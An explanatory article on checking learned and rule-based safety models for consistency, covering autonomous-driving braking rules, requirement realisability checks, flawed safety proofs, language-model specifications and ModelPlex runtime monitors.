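# Checking a learned safety model for consistency, and what to do when the check fails

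## What a safety model is and how it can be inconsistent

A safety model is the part of an automated system that judges whether a state, an action or a piece of text is safe. For example, it judges whether a self-driving car is far enough from the vehicle ahead, or whether a chatbot's reply may go out. Engineers write some safety models as rules, meaning written requirements precise enough to check, train others on data, and build some using both. The rest of the system relies on these judgements, so engineers need to find the bad ones, and they commonly do this by looking for inconsistency. An inconsistency can be a conflict among the rules, between the model's outputs and the rules, among the outputs, or between the model's assumptions and what sensors observe.

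Road-vehicle engineers use a narrower term, "safety-related model". In an overview of its standard 2846, the engineering body IEEE (2022) defines this as a representation of the safety-relevant side of driving, based on assumptions about what other road users can reasonably be expected to do. The model can be an equation, a driving policy, a set of loosely worded rules or a combination of these. The definition makes the assumptions part of the model, and much of the trouble with safety models comes from those assumptions.

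### Four examples

The best-known rule-based model for cars is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed at the driver-assistance firm Mobileye. Its central rule fixes a minimum gap to the car in front by working through a bad case. The front car brakes hard. The rear car takes a response time ρ to react, and may even be accelerating at a rate *a* meanwhile. Then it brakes at a rate of at least *b*. The gap is safe if the two still have not touched when both have stopped. For a wall, which is already standing still, the formula reduces to

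d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b

where *v* is the car's speed. Take 20 metres per second (72 km/h), a response time of half a second, *a* = 2 m/s² and *b* = 5 m/s², all purely illustrative values. The car covers 10.25 metres before the brakes bite and 44.1 metres after, so it needs about 54 metres. When the gap falls below that, the car must respond by braking. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes the approach as breaking safety down into concrete conditions that anyone can check, with a theorem that a car which meets them will not collide.

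A learned collision predictor has no such theorem. *SARAD* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a small language model with 0.6 billion parameters on 40,000 moments of simulated driving, half of them from the last three frames before a crash. Given the traffic and a proposed manoeuvre, the predictor returns a score between 0 and 1. If the score exceeds a preset threshold, the car drops the manoeuvre and follows a fixed rule such as emergency braking. The abstract mentions guaranteeing safety, but the results do not support this. Simulator episodes ended at a collision or after 40 seconds, and late in training they still averaged about 25 seconds, so many must have ended in a crash, some no doubt because the driving policy was still trying out different actions. *BADAS* (Goldshmidt, Scott and colleagues, 2025) instead trained its predictors on real dashcam video, using 40,000 clips for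 the larger version.

*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) describes a hybrid model for a small drone, part known and part learned. The known part is a simple equation of vertical flight. The learned part is a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives an estimate with a margin of error. It uses flight data to estimate the force the equation leaves out. The software uses both parts to compute the states from which the drone can still avoid the floor and ceiling, as long as the leftover force stays inside its 95 per cent band. A learning controller can take any action well inside that set of states, and a safe control takes over at the edge.

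Safety models for text can't rely on physical laws. A guard model is a learned model that labels text sent to or from a language model as safe or unsafe. In the simplest design that *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) describes, a classifier labels each user request "safe" or assigns it to one of several risk categories, and any request not labeled "safe" gets a fixed refusal. Other guard models take the rules as an input. For example, according to *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), gpt-oss-safeguard labels content under whatever policy the operator supplies.

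### Inconsistency in front of a wall

Suppose a car is doing 20 m/s towards a wall, and carries both the braking rule and a learned predictor.

Suppose someone now adds a second rule: speed up a little when a vehicle comes up fast from behind. With the wall 50 metres ahead and a lorry closing in, the rules conflict because the car must both brake and accelerate, and it cannot do both. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues discuss almost exactly this amendment, with a braking car in place of the wall, as a warning to anyone who wants to improve their definitions. Their own rules avoid this problem because each one only sets an upper limit on acceleration, so a car that obeys the lowest limit obeys them all.

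Without the new rule, the predictor gives the manoeuvre "hold this speed" at 40 metres a score of 0.1, which means comfortably safe. The braking rule requires 54 metres, so the output breaks the rule. This speed and distance form a counterexample, a specific input on which the model goes wrong.

The predictor's outputs can also conflict with one another, even where nobody has written a braking rule. Suppose it labels holding speed unsafe at 60 metres from a wall but safe at 50 metres from the same wall, at the same speed. These labels conflict because holding speed cannot be safer with less room.

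Finally, observation can refute an assumption even when the rules agree, the predictor obeys them and its outputs fit together. Suppose the road is wet and the brakes deliver 4 m/s² instead of the assumed 5. A car that starts responding 54 metres from the wall, and has the worst half-second the rule allows for, now needs 65 metres to stop, so it hits the wall at about 9 m/s, or 34 km/h.

Strictly speaking, the wet road is a mismatch between the model and the world, not an inconsistency inside the model. The proof shows that if the brakes deliver at least 5 m/s², the car stops in time. The proof is still valid on a wet road, but the brakes no longer deliver that much, so it gives no assurance about this car. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) gives the example of a verified model of a bouncing ball. Renaming its file from bouncing-ball.kyx to car.kyx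 and proving it again makes no actual car safer. The model is also inaccurate for real balls, because it assumes that a ball loses no speed when it bounces. A runtime check derived from the model therefore fails on any real ball.

Refuted assumptions are still worth treating alongside the other conflicts, because every guarantee depends on the assumptions. Also, once somebody writes down a measured 4 next to the assumption "at least 5", the two contradict each other, so a check can catch the conflict in much the same way as it catches the others.

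Designers also can't solve the problem by assuming the worst. RSS has to assume some limit on how hard the car in front can brake. If that car brakes harder, the proof no longer holds and the cars may crash. If designers set the limit at infinity, the car must treat every vehicle ahead as though it stood still, which makes normal traffic impossible. IEEE reports that German regulation lets designers assume at most 10 m/s². Some assumptions are not limited in this way, and IEEE's stated scope for standard 2846 excludes errors of perception and prediction.

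An experiment by Fisac and colleagues shows the value of checking a safety model's assumptions. Their drone's software assumed that unmodelled forces would change its vertical acceleration by no more than 2 m/s² in either direction. About 45 seconds into a flight, a fan near the floor came on. Without a check, the drone struck the ground repeatedly, even though its safety controller was running throughout. With the check, the software detected the mismatch and kept the drone out of the disturbed air for the rest of the flight. The comparison is clear, but it involved only one drone and one fan, and the check came with only a local guarantee.

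### What a conflict proves, and what agreement does not

Go back to the predictor that rejected 60 metres and accepted 50. Anyone who sees the two labels knows that at least one is wrong, without knowing the stopping distance. (On a dry road both are wrong, but the conflict alone does not reveal that.)

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) states this in general form. If a relation P among inputs guarantees a relation Q among the true answers, and the model's outputs for some inputs that satisfy P violate Q, then the model is wrong on at least one of those inputs. In the wall example, P is "same speed, shorter gap" and Q is "not safer". The check doesn't require knowing the true answers, but if it is doubtful that P guarantees Q, the verdict is doubtful too.

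They tested the method on Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays too well for a human to mark its individual judgements. Rotating or mirroring a board doesn't change who should win if there are no pawns and no castling. Across 200,000 such positions, Leela's evaluation, on a scale from −1 to 1, shifted by more than 0.05 in 20.2 per cent of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09 per cent. Errors as large as the latter were rare, but a beginner could recognise them.

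A guard can be perfectly consistent and still be useless. A guard that blocks every text returns the same label however the input is reworded, and so does a guard that passes every text. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) uses these two as its limiting cases. The first lets no forbidden text through, and the second blocks no permitted text.

Less artificial models can also be consistently wrong. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on finance questions, varying each question in up to ten ways, for instance by paraphrasing it, translating it or reordering the options. Of 2,014 wrong answers, 60 per cent were highly consistent across the variants, and in 77.7 per cent of those the model gave the identical wrong answer every time. By comparison, about 90 per cent of all answers were that consistent. The paper's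 counts imply that a consistent answer was wrong about 6 per cent of the time and an inconsistent one about 34 per cent. Consistency is therefore fairly useful evidence of correctness, but it can't certify an answer, because most of the errors are among the answers that a consistency filter would approve.

How well consistency indicates correctness also varies a great deal. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which students drew 50 answers per question from the older GPT-4.1 models. Agreement among the samples was associated with correctness in all twelve conditions, but never strongly. On graduate-level science questions, when at least 80 per cent of the largest model's samples agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48 per cent of the time. In a medical case study, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found that more self-consistent models were more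 vulnerable to mistakes that clinicians had confirmed, after controlling for benchmark scores. These are question-answering tests, and the exact rates may not carry over to guard models or collision predictors, but those models can also be consistent and wrong.

*Position* (2026) argues that developers should optimise language models directly for self-consistency, partly because judging outputs in groups often requires no outside source of truth. This may well improve models, but training can also remove a conflict by making both answers wrong in the same way, and a consistency check won't detect that error.

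### Before deployment and at runtime

Engineers can look for many of these conflicts before a system goes into service. The strongest method is formal verification, a mathematical proof that the system meets a rule in every case its model covers. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) applies it to the RSS braking rules. The proof uses an invariant, a condition that stays true once it is true. Here, the invariant is that the cars keep enough distance to stop before colliding. The proof shows that this condition holds at the start, that every round of control and motion preserves it, and that it rules out a collision. This covers infinitely many situations, whereas testing can reveal failures but cannot show that there are none. *Verification of the learned model*, guidance from the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, accepts either testing or analysis as evidence, but warns that assumptions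 about the environment are hard to specify and verify with either method.

Proving a controller safe in advance leaves two gaps. A controller that is still learning has no settled behaviour, so it can't be verified upfront even if it happens to be safe, as *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) points out. A proof also can't establish that the road is dry on a given day.

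A runtime check covers only the system's current situation, but that situation is real rather than modelled. The check also has to look ahead. At 20 m/s the car needs 40 metres to stop even with no delay, so an alarm at 30 metres is correct but too late. Platzer's approach combines the two methods by doing most of the proof offline and using monitors to establish the remaining facts while the system runs. The monitors check that the proof allows the chosen action and that the world is changing as the model allows.

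The response to a failed check depends on when it fails. If two rules conflict at the design stage, engineers can rewrite one of them, because the system isn't running yet. On the road, the alarm has to trigger a fallback, a simpler behaviour that takes over, such as braking. For a chatbot, the fallback is the fixed refusal. The fallback gives time for a repair but doesn't correct the model. If an earlier hard stop had revealed the weak brakes, the car could slow down at once. Repairing the model would mean replacing 5 with 4 in the formula, accepting the 65-metre gap, and checking the proof again with the new value before returning to normal driving.

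Fisac and colleagues' drone went through this sequence in another flight. It started with a cautious, hand-set bound on the unmodelled force. After ten seconds of data, the software updated the bound, but the new one was too optimistic. The drone soon measured forces close to the edge of that bound, confidence in the model fell below the threshold, and the safe control repeatedly took over and kept the drone away from the floor. After twenty seconds of data, the software computed a third bound, which allowed more freedom than the first but less than the second. The drone went back to following its planned path, and the model check did not interrupt it again.

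## Checking the rules for contradictions

The conflict between braking for a wall and accelerating away from a lorry is easy to spot because it involves only two rules. A real requirements document can contain hundreds of rules, and some may conflict only after a rare sequence of events. Engineers therefore translate the rules into logic and search for conflicts with a solver, a program that looks for cases satisfying a set of formulas. A rule set can pass a weak version of this test and fail a stronger one.

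### Four tests

The weakest test is satisfiability, which checks whether at least one behaviour obeys all the rules. For example, the motorway rules "keep a gap of at least 40 m" and "never brake harder than 3 m/s²" are satisfiable together because a car driving along an empty road can obey both. A set of rules fails this test only if no behaviour obeys them all in any circumstances, as would happen if a third rule required the car always to have another vehicle within 30 m ahead.

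A satisfiable set can still contain a rule that never does anything. Suppose one rule caps speed at 120 km/h and another requires an alarm above 130. No behaviour that obeys the cap triggers the alarm rule, so the alarm rule is vacuous. To test a rule, the solver searches for a behaviour that triggers it and obeys every rule in the set. If it finds none, the rule is vacuous. A vacuous rule may be a deliberate backstop in case another rule is broken, or it may be a mistake, such as a limit in the wrong units.

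Rules with deadlines can also conflict through their timing. Suppose a car must stay in its lane for 5 seconds after any lane change, and must leave a lane within 3 seconds of detecting that it is closed ahead. If the car detects a closure 1 second after a lane change, it must leave the lane by second 4 but stay in it until second 5. At second 1 it hasn't broken any rule, but anything it does from then on will break one. Real-time rules are consistent if every history that has broken no rule so far has some continuation that obeys them all.

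Realisability asks for more than a lucky continuation. A rule set is realisable if some controller can obey it whatever the environment does, where the environment is everything outside the controller, such as other drivers and the weather. The two motorway rules fail this test. Once another car cuts in 20 m ahead, no action obeys both. (The tests don't form a strict ladder. If a controller can steer clear of a timing trap, the rules may be realisable even though the trap exists.)

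### What the solver returns

When a set of rules is unrealisable, engineers need to know which ones to change. *Spectra* (2019) describes a specification language of the same name and its tools, which help in two main ways. They can find an unrealisable core, which is a subset of the rules that is unrealisable but becomes realisable if any one rule is removed. They can also produce a counter-strategy, which is a way for the environment to force any controller to break a rule.

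The core of the motorway rules contains only the gap rule. When a car appears 20 m ahead, that rule is broken at once, however hard the car behind brakes, so relaxing the braking limit would not help. The gap rule has to allow time to restore the gap. For example, engineers could rewrite it as "when the gap falls below 40 m, restore it within 3 seconds".

The two rules now conflict. In this example, both cars are travelling at 20 m/s when the one in front cuts in 20 m ahead and then holds its speed. Braking at *b* for *t* seconds widens the gap by ½*bt*², so three seconds at the permitted 3 m/s² add 13.5 m, for a gap of 33.5 m. Restoring the required gap in that time would take about 4.4 m/s². The core therefore contains both rules, and the counter-strategy is to cut in at 20 m and then hold speed.

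A deadline of 4 seconds would resolve this case, since the gap grows by 24 m in that time. But if the car in front also brakes at 3 m/s² until it stops, the gap stays at 20 m even after both cars have stopped, so no deadline is long enough. Engineers must then either weaken the gap rule further or add assumptions about the environment. At a minimum, those assumptions must include that a car cutting in leaves 20 m and doesn't slow down for 4 seconds.

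A rule set can also have several cores. *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* (2019) describes an arbiter that shares a resource between two clients. Two rules, one for each client, require it to grant that client's requests eventually, and a third forbids any grant while a certain signal is off. If the signal never comes on, the third rule conflicts with each of the others, so there are two cores, and resolving only one conflict leaves the set unrealisable. Again, one can either weaken the rules, by letting a request wait while the signal is off or the other client has its turn, or add an assumption that rules out this case.

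### Running the checks on real requirements

NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) lets engineers run such checks without writing logic by hand. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025) explains that they write each requirement in a restricted form of English with up to five fields: scope, condition, component, timing and response. The new gap rule might be written as "when gap < 40 the controller shall within 3 seconds satisfy gap >= 40". Only the component, the word "shall" and the response are required.

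FRET translates each requirement into metric temporal logic, which can express time limits. It also produces a plain description and a diagram of the requirement, which *Why just FRET when you can Refactor?* (2022) recommends using to check that the engineer wrote what they meant. This check is needed because a solver can't detect a rule that is consistent but wrong. FRET can also pass the formulas to the verification tool Kind 2 and generate runtime monitors from the same requirements.

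*Plenty to FRET About* (2026) used FRET on the requirements for a robot that helps people dress. The tool grouped related requirements and used Kind 2 to check each group for realisability. The check found conflicts, so the researchers changed the requirements and ran it again, because changing one requirement can create a conflict elsewhere.

The study also shows the limits of the check. In the category covering the team's capabilities and authority, the check timed out on several groups, so it is unknown whether those groups are realisable. Three errors arose because the requirements didn't specify the robot's starting state in enough detail, a problem the researchers left for future work. They also checked each category separately, which can't detect clashes between rules in different categories.

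FRET also drops probabilities for this check, so it treats "with 95 per cent probability, do X" as "do X". A conflict between rules that originally included probabilities may therefore be a false alarm, because two rules that can't both hold every time may well both hold most of the time. Two of the requirements listed as conflicting originally included probabilities.

### Proofs that succeed for the wrong reason

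Adding an assumption is often the easiest way to make rules realisable, but a badly chosen one can make a proof worthless. *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues, 2022) presents models of a car in which a faulty controller has a valid, machine-checked proof of safety. Differential dynamic logic describes systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion.

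The driving model runs in a loop. The environment places an obstacle ahead of the car. An ordinary driving controller requests an acceleration, and a safety controller either approves it or brakes hard. The car then moves for up to *T* seconds. The proof has to show that the car never passes the obstacle, assuming that the obstacle is at least the car's braking distance away at the start of each round. This assumption seems reasonable, since no controller can avoid an obstacle that appears right in front of the bumper.

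The fault is in the safety controller. It approves a request if the car, accelerating as hard as possible for one period, would not pass the obstacle. It doesn't check whether the car could then stop. Suppose the car is stationary 1 m from an obstacle, the period is 1 second, the maximum acceleration is 2 m/s² and the assumed braking is 3 m/s². Maximum acceleration would take the car exactly 1 m, so the safety controller approves the driving controller's request for 1.8 m/s². A second later, the car has moved 0.9 m and is travelling at 1.8 m/s. It needs 0.54 m to stop but has only 0.1 m left.

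The proof succeeds anyway. The assumption requires the obstacle to be at least 0.54 m ahead when the next round starts. An obstacle that has stayed where it was violates this, and the logic discards any run that violates an assumption. The theorem is correct, but it only shows that the car hits nothing in runs where the obstacle has jumped at least 0.44 m further away.

Selvaraj and colleagues prevent this by adding a requirement for the invariant, the property that every round must preserve. From any state the invariant allows, the environment must be free to leave the obstacle where it is. The invariant "the car has not passed the obstacle" fails this requirement because it allows the state with 0.1 m left, where the car can no longer stop in time. The stronger invariant "the car can still stop in time" meets the requirement, but the faulty controller doesn't preserve it, so the proof now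 fails, as it should. A corrected controller requires the same gap as the braking rule for the wall, with *T* as the response time. In the example, this gap is 1.67 m, so a car 1 m from the obstacle would not be allowed to accelerate.

Another of their models assumes too much about the driving controller: that it never requests an acceleration that would carry the car further than its braking distance in one period. The car is then safe whatever the safety controller does, so the proof doesn't verify that controller. Engineers can detect this by deleting the safety controller and trying the proof again. If the proof still works, the controller hasn't been verified. In the extreme case, the assumptions contradict one another, so the model has no possible runs and every claim about the system is vacuously true. Proving that at least one run exists rules out such a contradiction, but it doesn't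 reveal assumptions that are merely too strong.

Monitoring the assumptions while the car is driving wouldn't fully make up for either mistake. In the first model the alarm comes after the car has taken the fatal action, and in the second it may cause needless braking. The same loophole exists when software builds a controller directly from the rules, because the controller can satisfy "if the assumptions hold, the car is safe" by making the assumptions false. A "realisable" verdict should therefore be treated with as much suspicion as a proof.

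### Deciding which rule gives way

Sometimes engineers want to keep two conflicting rules and must decide in advance which one gives way. The simplest method is a strict ranking. In the example where a car cut in at 20 m, the following car had 3 seconds to restore the gap. Braking at 3 m/s² restores it about 0.7 seconds late, while braking at 4.4 m/s² restores it on time but exceeds the braking limit. If the gap rule ranks first, the following car brakes harder. If the braking limit ranks first, it restores the gap late. A strict ranking always settles such a conflict, but it ignores how badly each rule is broken. With the gap rule on top, the car would brake violently to avoid being a tenth of a second late, even with a lorry close behind.

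In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues describe a looser scheme that they used on self-driving cars at the company nuTonomy. A rulebook is a set of rules with a partial ranking, and each rule measures how badly an outcome violates it. One rule can outrank another, the two can be equivalent, or they can be incomparable, meaning the rulebook doesn't rank them against each other (*Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, 2021).

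If designers leave the gap rule and the braking limit incomparable, neither manoeuvre ranks above the other. The rulebook can still be used to reject braking at 6 m/s², which violates the limit by more than braking at 4.4 m/s² does and is no better on the gap rule. Designers don't have to invent a ranking they can't defend, but the rulebook no longer gives a unique answer, so something else has to choose among the remaining manoeuvres. Censi and colleagues also work out which later changes to a rulebook preserve the constraints already in it.

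Least-violation planning uses such a priority order to search for the trajectory that breaks the rules least. The car can then still act when it can't obey every rule, but the guarantee no longer holds, because the theorem behind the braking rule doesn't cover a car that breaks the rule even slightly. This kind of planning can also hide drafting errors. If two rules always conflict because somebody mistyped a number, the planner still returns a trajectory, and the only sign of the error is continual small violations. It is safer to check realisability first and to use priorities for the conflicts that engineers have decided to accept.

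### Rules written for language models

Developers of language models also publish rules, in long specifications written in ordinary English. A realisability checker needs formulas rather than instructions such as "be honest", so researchers look for contradictions in the rules by testing how models behave. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) generated more than 300,000 scenarios that each force a choice between values, and collected responses from twelve models. Where the models disagreed strongly, they violated the specification 5 to 13 times as often as elsewhere. The study traced problems to principles that contradict each other, wording too coarse to distinguish better responses from worse ones, and ambiguous passages.

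Like the consistency checks on the chess engine, this method flags problems without anyone knowing the right answer, but its results are less conclusive. Models from different developers have systematically different priorities, so they can disagree about a scenario that the rules settle clearly, and someone has to read the flagged cases. Agreement doesn't show that a rule is free of problems either, because the models may share a tendency unrelated to the rule's wording.

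*Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that when principles conflict, the choice between them falls to the annotators who rank a model's answers and to the training algorithm. The model then learns a priority that nobody wrote down. The same problem arises when a guard model applies a written policy that contradicts itself.

*SpecEval* (2025) ran a related check on 16 models from six developers. It used each developer's own models to judge whether its models' outputs followed its specification, and found compliance gaps of up to 20 per cent. These gaps don't show that the rules conflict, because a model can also fail to follow clear rules.

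Developers mostly settle conflicts by ranking instructions. In a version of its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) gave every instruction a level of authority, with higher levels overriding lower ones. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the October 2026 revision, which organises the guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI calls faithfulness the foundation, but the formal ranking still applies to instructions. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the hierarchy is essentially unchanged. Instructions at the highest level, called root, can come only from the Spec itself. Users can explicitly override user-level principles, and guidelines are weak defaults that context alone can override.

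This chain settles many conflicts. If a user's request breaks a root-level rule, the model should follow the rule, however the user words the request. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues that models should follow the chain even when some people dislike the result, because otherwise the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

The ranking can't settle a conflict between two principles at the same level, and it helps only once the model has decided that a rule applies. For example, root-level rules cover exposing private personal information, but the model still has to judge whether summarising a neighbour's public posts does that. Mowshowitz observes that the five values are "frequently in conflict". In one of the Spec's examples, a user wants to send an angry email that they may later regret. The model can point this out and help the user reflect, but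 must not treat its guess about what they will later want as their decision. This guidance helps with a clash between care and agency, though the model still has to judge when to speak up. Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they teach little about hard cases.

In the first Model Spec, OpenAI (2024) reserved firm rules for high-stakes matters and said they were unsuitable for resolving many other conflicts, such as those over how to handle controversial topics.

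Microsoft's 37-page draft code of conduct for its own MAI models (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*) has a simpler ranking. The code comes first, the policies of the organisation deploying the model second and the user's preferences third (Hennis, 2026, *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*). Web pages, files and the outputs of other AI systems carry no authority by default. A model must fail at its task if success would "meaningfully violate" the code.

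That last clause makes many of the rules easier to obey together, because a model that does nothing breaks no prohibition. Duties to act are harder to reconcile. For instance, the draft forbids models to hide information from human auditors, which could clash with an operator's promise to keep a user's data private. The ranking puts the code above the promise, but it doesn't specify how much the auditor needs to see, and the word "meaningfully" also leaves room for judgement.

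There is little evidence yet of how well either ranking works in practice. Microsoft was not using its draft in training when the draft was published in September 2026. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec.

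## Checking decisions and assumptions while the system runs

A car whose controller has a valid safety proof can still crash if the software on board differs from the controller in the proof, or if the world behaves differently from the proof's model. Two runtime checks detect these mismatches. A controller monitor checks each chosen action against the actions the proof allows, and a model monitor checks each change in the world against the changes the model allows. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) derives both checks from the verified model, so engineers don't have to guess which conditions to monitor.

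### From a proof to a formula

Suppose a car is on a straight track with a wall at position 0. The car's position *p*, in metres, must stay positive, and a negative velocity *v* moves it towards the wall. The controller chooses a new velocity at least once every *T* seconds.

ModelPlex starts from a hybrid model, which is a short program that combines software decisions with continuous motion. In each round of this program, the controller first picks any velocity for which *p* + *Tv* is positive. The position then changes at the rate *v* for at most *T* seconds, and the next round begins. The model doesn't specify how the controller chooses among the permitted velocities, so it covers a cautious controller, an aggressive one and a neural network alike. (It does let the car change speed instantly, which real cars can't do. A model with braking would lead to a longer formula, like the one for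 the stopping distance.)

The next step is to prove offline that the car never reaches the wall. The invariant is *p* > 0. During a round at constant velocity, the car is always between *p* and *p* + *Tv*. Both are positive, so the car stays clear of the wall and starts the next round from a positive position. Mitsch and Platzer do such proofs in differential dynamic logic with the theorem prover KeYmaera X.

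The prover then turns the model into a formula that an on-board computer can evaluate. Write *p* for the position at the start of a round, and *p*⁺, *v*⁺ and *t*⁺ for the position, velocity and elapsed time at the end. The formula has to settle whether the model has at least one run that leads from the old value to the new ones. Nobody can answer this in advance, because it depends on the measurements, but the prover can simplify the question. "Pick any velocity" becomes "there is a velocity", and that velocity can only be *v*⁺. The equation of motion becomes its solution, *p* + *v*⁺*t*⁺. This leaves three pieces of plain arithmetic:

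*p* + *Tv*⁺ > 0, *p*⁺ = *p* + *v*⁺*t*⁺, 0 ≤ *t*⁺ ≤ *T*

Together, these conditions form the model monitor. The controller monitor runs before the car moves, so it leaves out the motion. It checks the first condition and some bookkeeping, such as whether the controller has altered the position reading.

At each control step, the software puts the current numbers into the formula. The expensive algebra is over by then, and the remaining work grows only in proportion to the formula's length. For a water tank, a cruise control, a ground robot and a speed-limit system, KeYmaera X generated the controller monitors automatically in 0.3 to 23.4 seconds. They contained between 12 and 163 arithmetic, comparison and logical operators. Model monitors are larger. The tank's had 58 operators, against 12 for its controller monitor. (Engineers can also use the controller formula before deployment, to prove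 that a neural network never picks a forbidden action.)

### The two monitors at work

Suppose the car is at *p* = 10 m, *T* is 0.5 seconds, and the controller commands −15 m/s. Since 10 − 0.5 × 15 = 2.5, the car will still have at least 2.5 m left when the controller next runs, so the command passes. A command of −25 m/s gives −2.5 m and fails, because the car could hit the wall before the controller runs again. The system discards that command and uses a fallback, which here is to stop.

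Suppose the car carries out the permitted command, and half a second later the sensor reads 1.0 m when the model predicted 2.5 m. The second condition fails, so the measurement has refuted the model even though the decision was allowed.

The car hasn't hit anything yet, so a monitor that checked only whether *p* > 0 would have raised no alarm. But the car covered 9 m in half a second, which is 18 m/s, or 20 per cent faster than commanded. If the controller now commands −1.9 m/s, the controller monitor computes 1.0 − 0.95 = 0.05 and allows the command. If the car is again 20 per cent too fast, it covers 1.14 m and hits the wall.

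The alarm doesn't identify the cause. The wheels may have slipped, or the speed control may be badly calibrated. The clock may also be slow, since a car travelling at 15 m/s covers the same 9 m in 0.6 seconds.

Mitsch and Platzer simulated both kinds of alarm on a water tank that must not overflow, with a controller that set a new flow every 2 seconds. At 4 seconds, the controller monitor rejected an unsafe flow, and the fallback drained the tank instead. Between 12 and 14 seconds, a disturbance raised the level by an extra 0.05 per second, which added up to a tenth of the permitted maximum over the cycle. The controller monitor raised no alarm because the commanded flow was fine. The model monitor detected the disturbance at 14 seconds. The fallback then kept the tank from overflowing, but only because the disturbance was small.

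A model monitor can only detect a deviation after it has happened, so Mitsch and Platzer add a third check, the prediction monitor. Engineers set a limit on how far the real motion may stray from the model, because without one no check can guarantee anything about the next half-second. The monitor passes an action only if it is safe for every deviation within that limit. Suppose the car may approach the wall up to 3 m/s faster than commanded. A command of −15 m/s still leaves at least 1.0 m, so it passes. A command of −17 m/s would leave 1.5 m if the car moved exactly as commanded, but with the extra 3 m/s the car could reach the wall, so the command fails.

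### Why passing the check is enough

The proof carries over to the real car if the car starts at a positive position and the model monitor passes after every round. Each time the monitor passes, the model can produce that round from the point where the previous one ended, so the model can produce the whole run. The proof covers every run of the model, so the car is still in a state that satisfies the invariant. This argument doesn't require proving anything about the real controller's code.

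For this car the conclusion seems trivial, since a position sensor directly shows whether *p* is positive. The conclusion is more useful when the invariant is "the car can still stop in time", which no sensor measures. Such an invariant also ensures that the fallback still works.

Mitsch and Platzer point out that checking the invariant alone at runtime would not be enough. Once the car has left the invariant, the proof no longer shows that any action is safe. Even while the car is still inside, checking the invariant doesn't establish whether the real car is following the model.

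A failed controller check is also much easier to recover from than a failed model check. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) proves that a fallback preserves the invariant when it replaces a bad command that hasn't yet taken effect. For a failed model check, the paper proves only that the system would have stayed safe if the fallback had acted at the start of the round in which the world departed from the model. That round is over by the time the check fails, so the fallback needs some safety margin.

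### When the readings are slightly wrong

The formula *p*⁺ = *p* + *v*⁺*t*⁺ requires an exact match, and no real sensor is accurate enough to provide one. In the same 2018 paper, Mitsch and Platzer assume that a reading may be wrong by up to a known amount. This makes the check on commands stricter, because a command must be safe for every true position that the reading allows. The check on the model becomes looser, because the model passes if at least some true positions allowed by the readings fit the formula.

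Suppose the car's sensor may be wrong by 0.5 m either way. A reading of 10 m allows a true position as low as 9.5 m, so a command of −15 m/s may bring the car to 2.0 m. The next reading could be 1.5 m, which on its own allows a true position of 1.0 m. That is still positive, so the command passes. At −18 m/s, the car may reach 0.5 m, where the sensor could read 0 m, and that reading allows a true position of −0.5 m. The command fails, even though the car couldn't have reached the wall. The proof is this strict because the next decision will rely on the new reading alone, so that reading must rule out every unsafe position.

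For the model check, a first reading of 10 m and a velocity of −15 m/s predict a true position between 2.0 and 3.0 m. A second reading of 1.0 m puts the true position between 0.5 and 1.5 m. These ranges don't overlap, so the model still fails. With a second reading of 1.6 m, the true position could be as high as 2.1 m, so the model would pass, as it would with any second reading from 1.5 to 3.5 m.

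With this tolerance, the check can miss slow drift because it compares only two readings at a time. Mitsch and Platzer illustrate this with an aircraft that measures the speed of an intruder. The model assumes a constant speed of 0.5 in the example's units. The sensor may be off by up to 0.1, so two readings of the same speed can differ by up to 0.2. When the true speed drifted, the check accepted two drifting readings and raised the alarm only at the third, which differed from the previous reading by more than 0.2.

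Comparing each reading only with the previous one can miss a contradiction, so a better check keeps track of the range of true values consistent with all readings so far. Suppose each reading is within 0.10 of the true value, and the readings are 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80. The pairwise check accepts them all because each differs from the last by only 0.15. But the first reading limits the true value to between 0.40 and 0.60, and the second narrows this to between 0.55 and 0.60. The third requires a value of at least 0.70, which is outside that range, so the check raises an alarm. Tracking the range also lets the controller act less cautiously, because it has fewer possible true values to guard against.

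All these guarantees assume that the sensor's error never exceeds its stated bound, so they don't cover a faulty sensor. Mitsch and Platzer leave faults and outliers to sensor fusion, which combines readings from several sensors.

### Running the formula on real hardware

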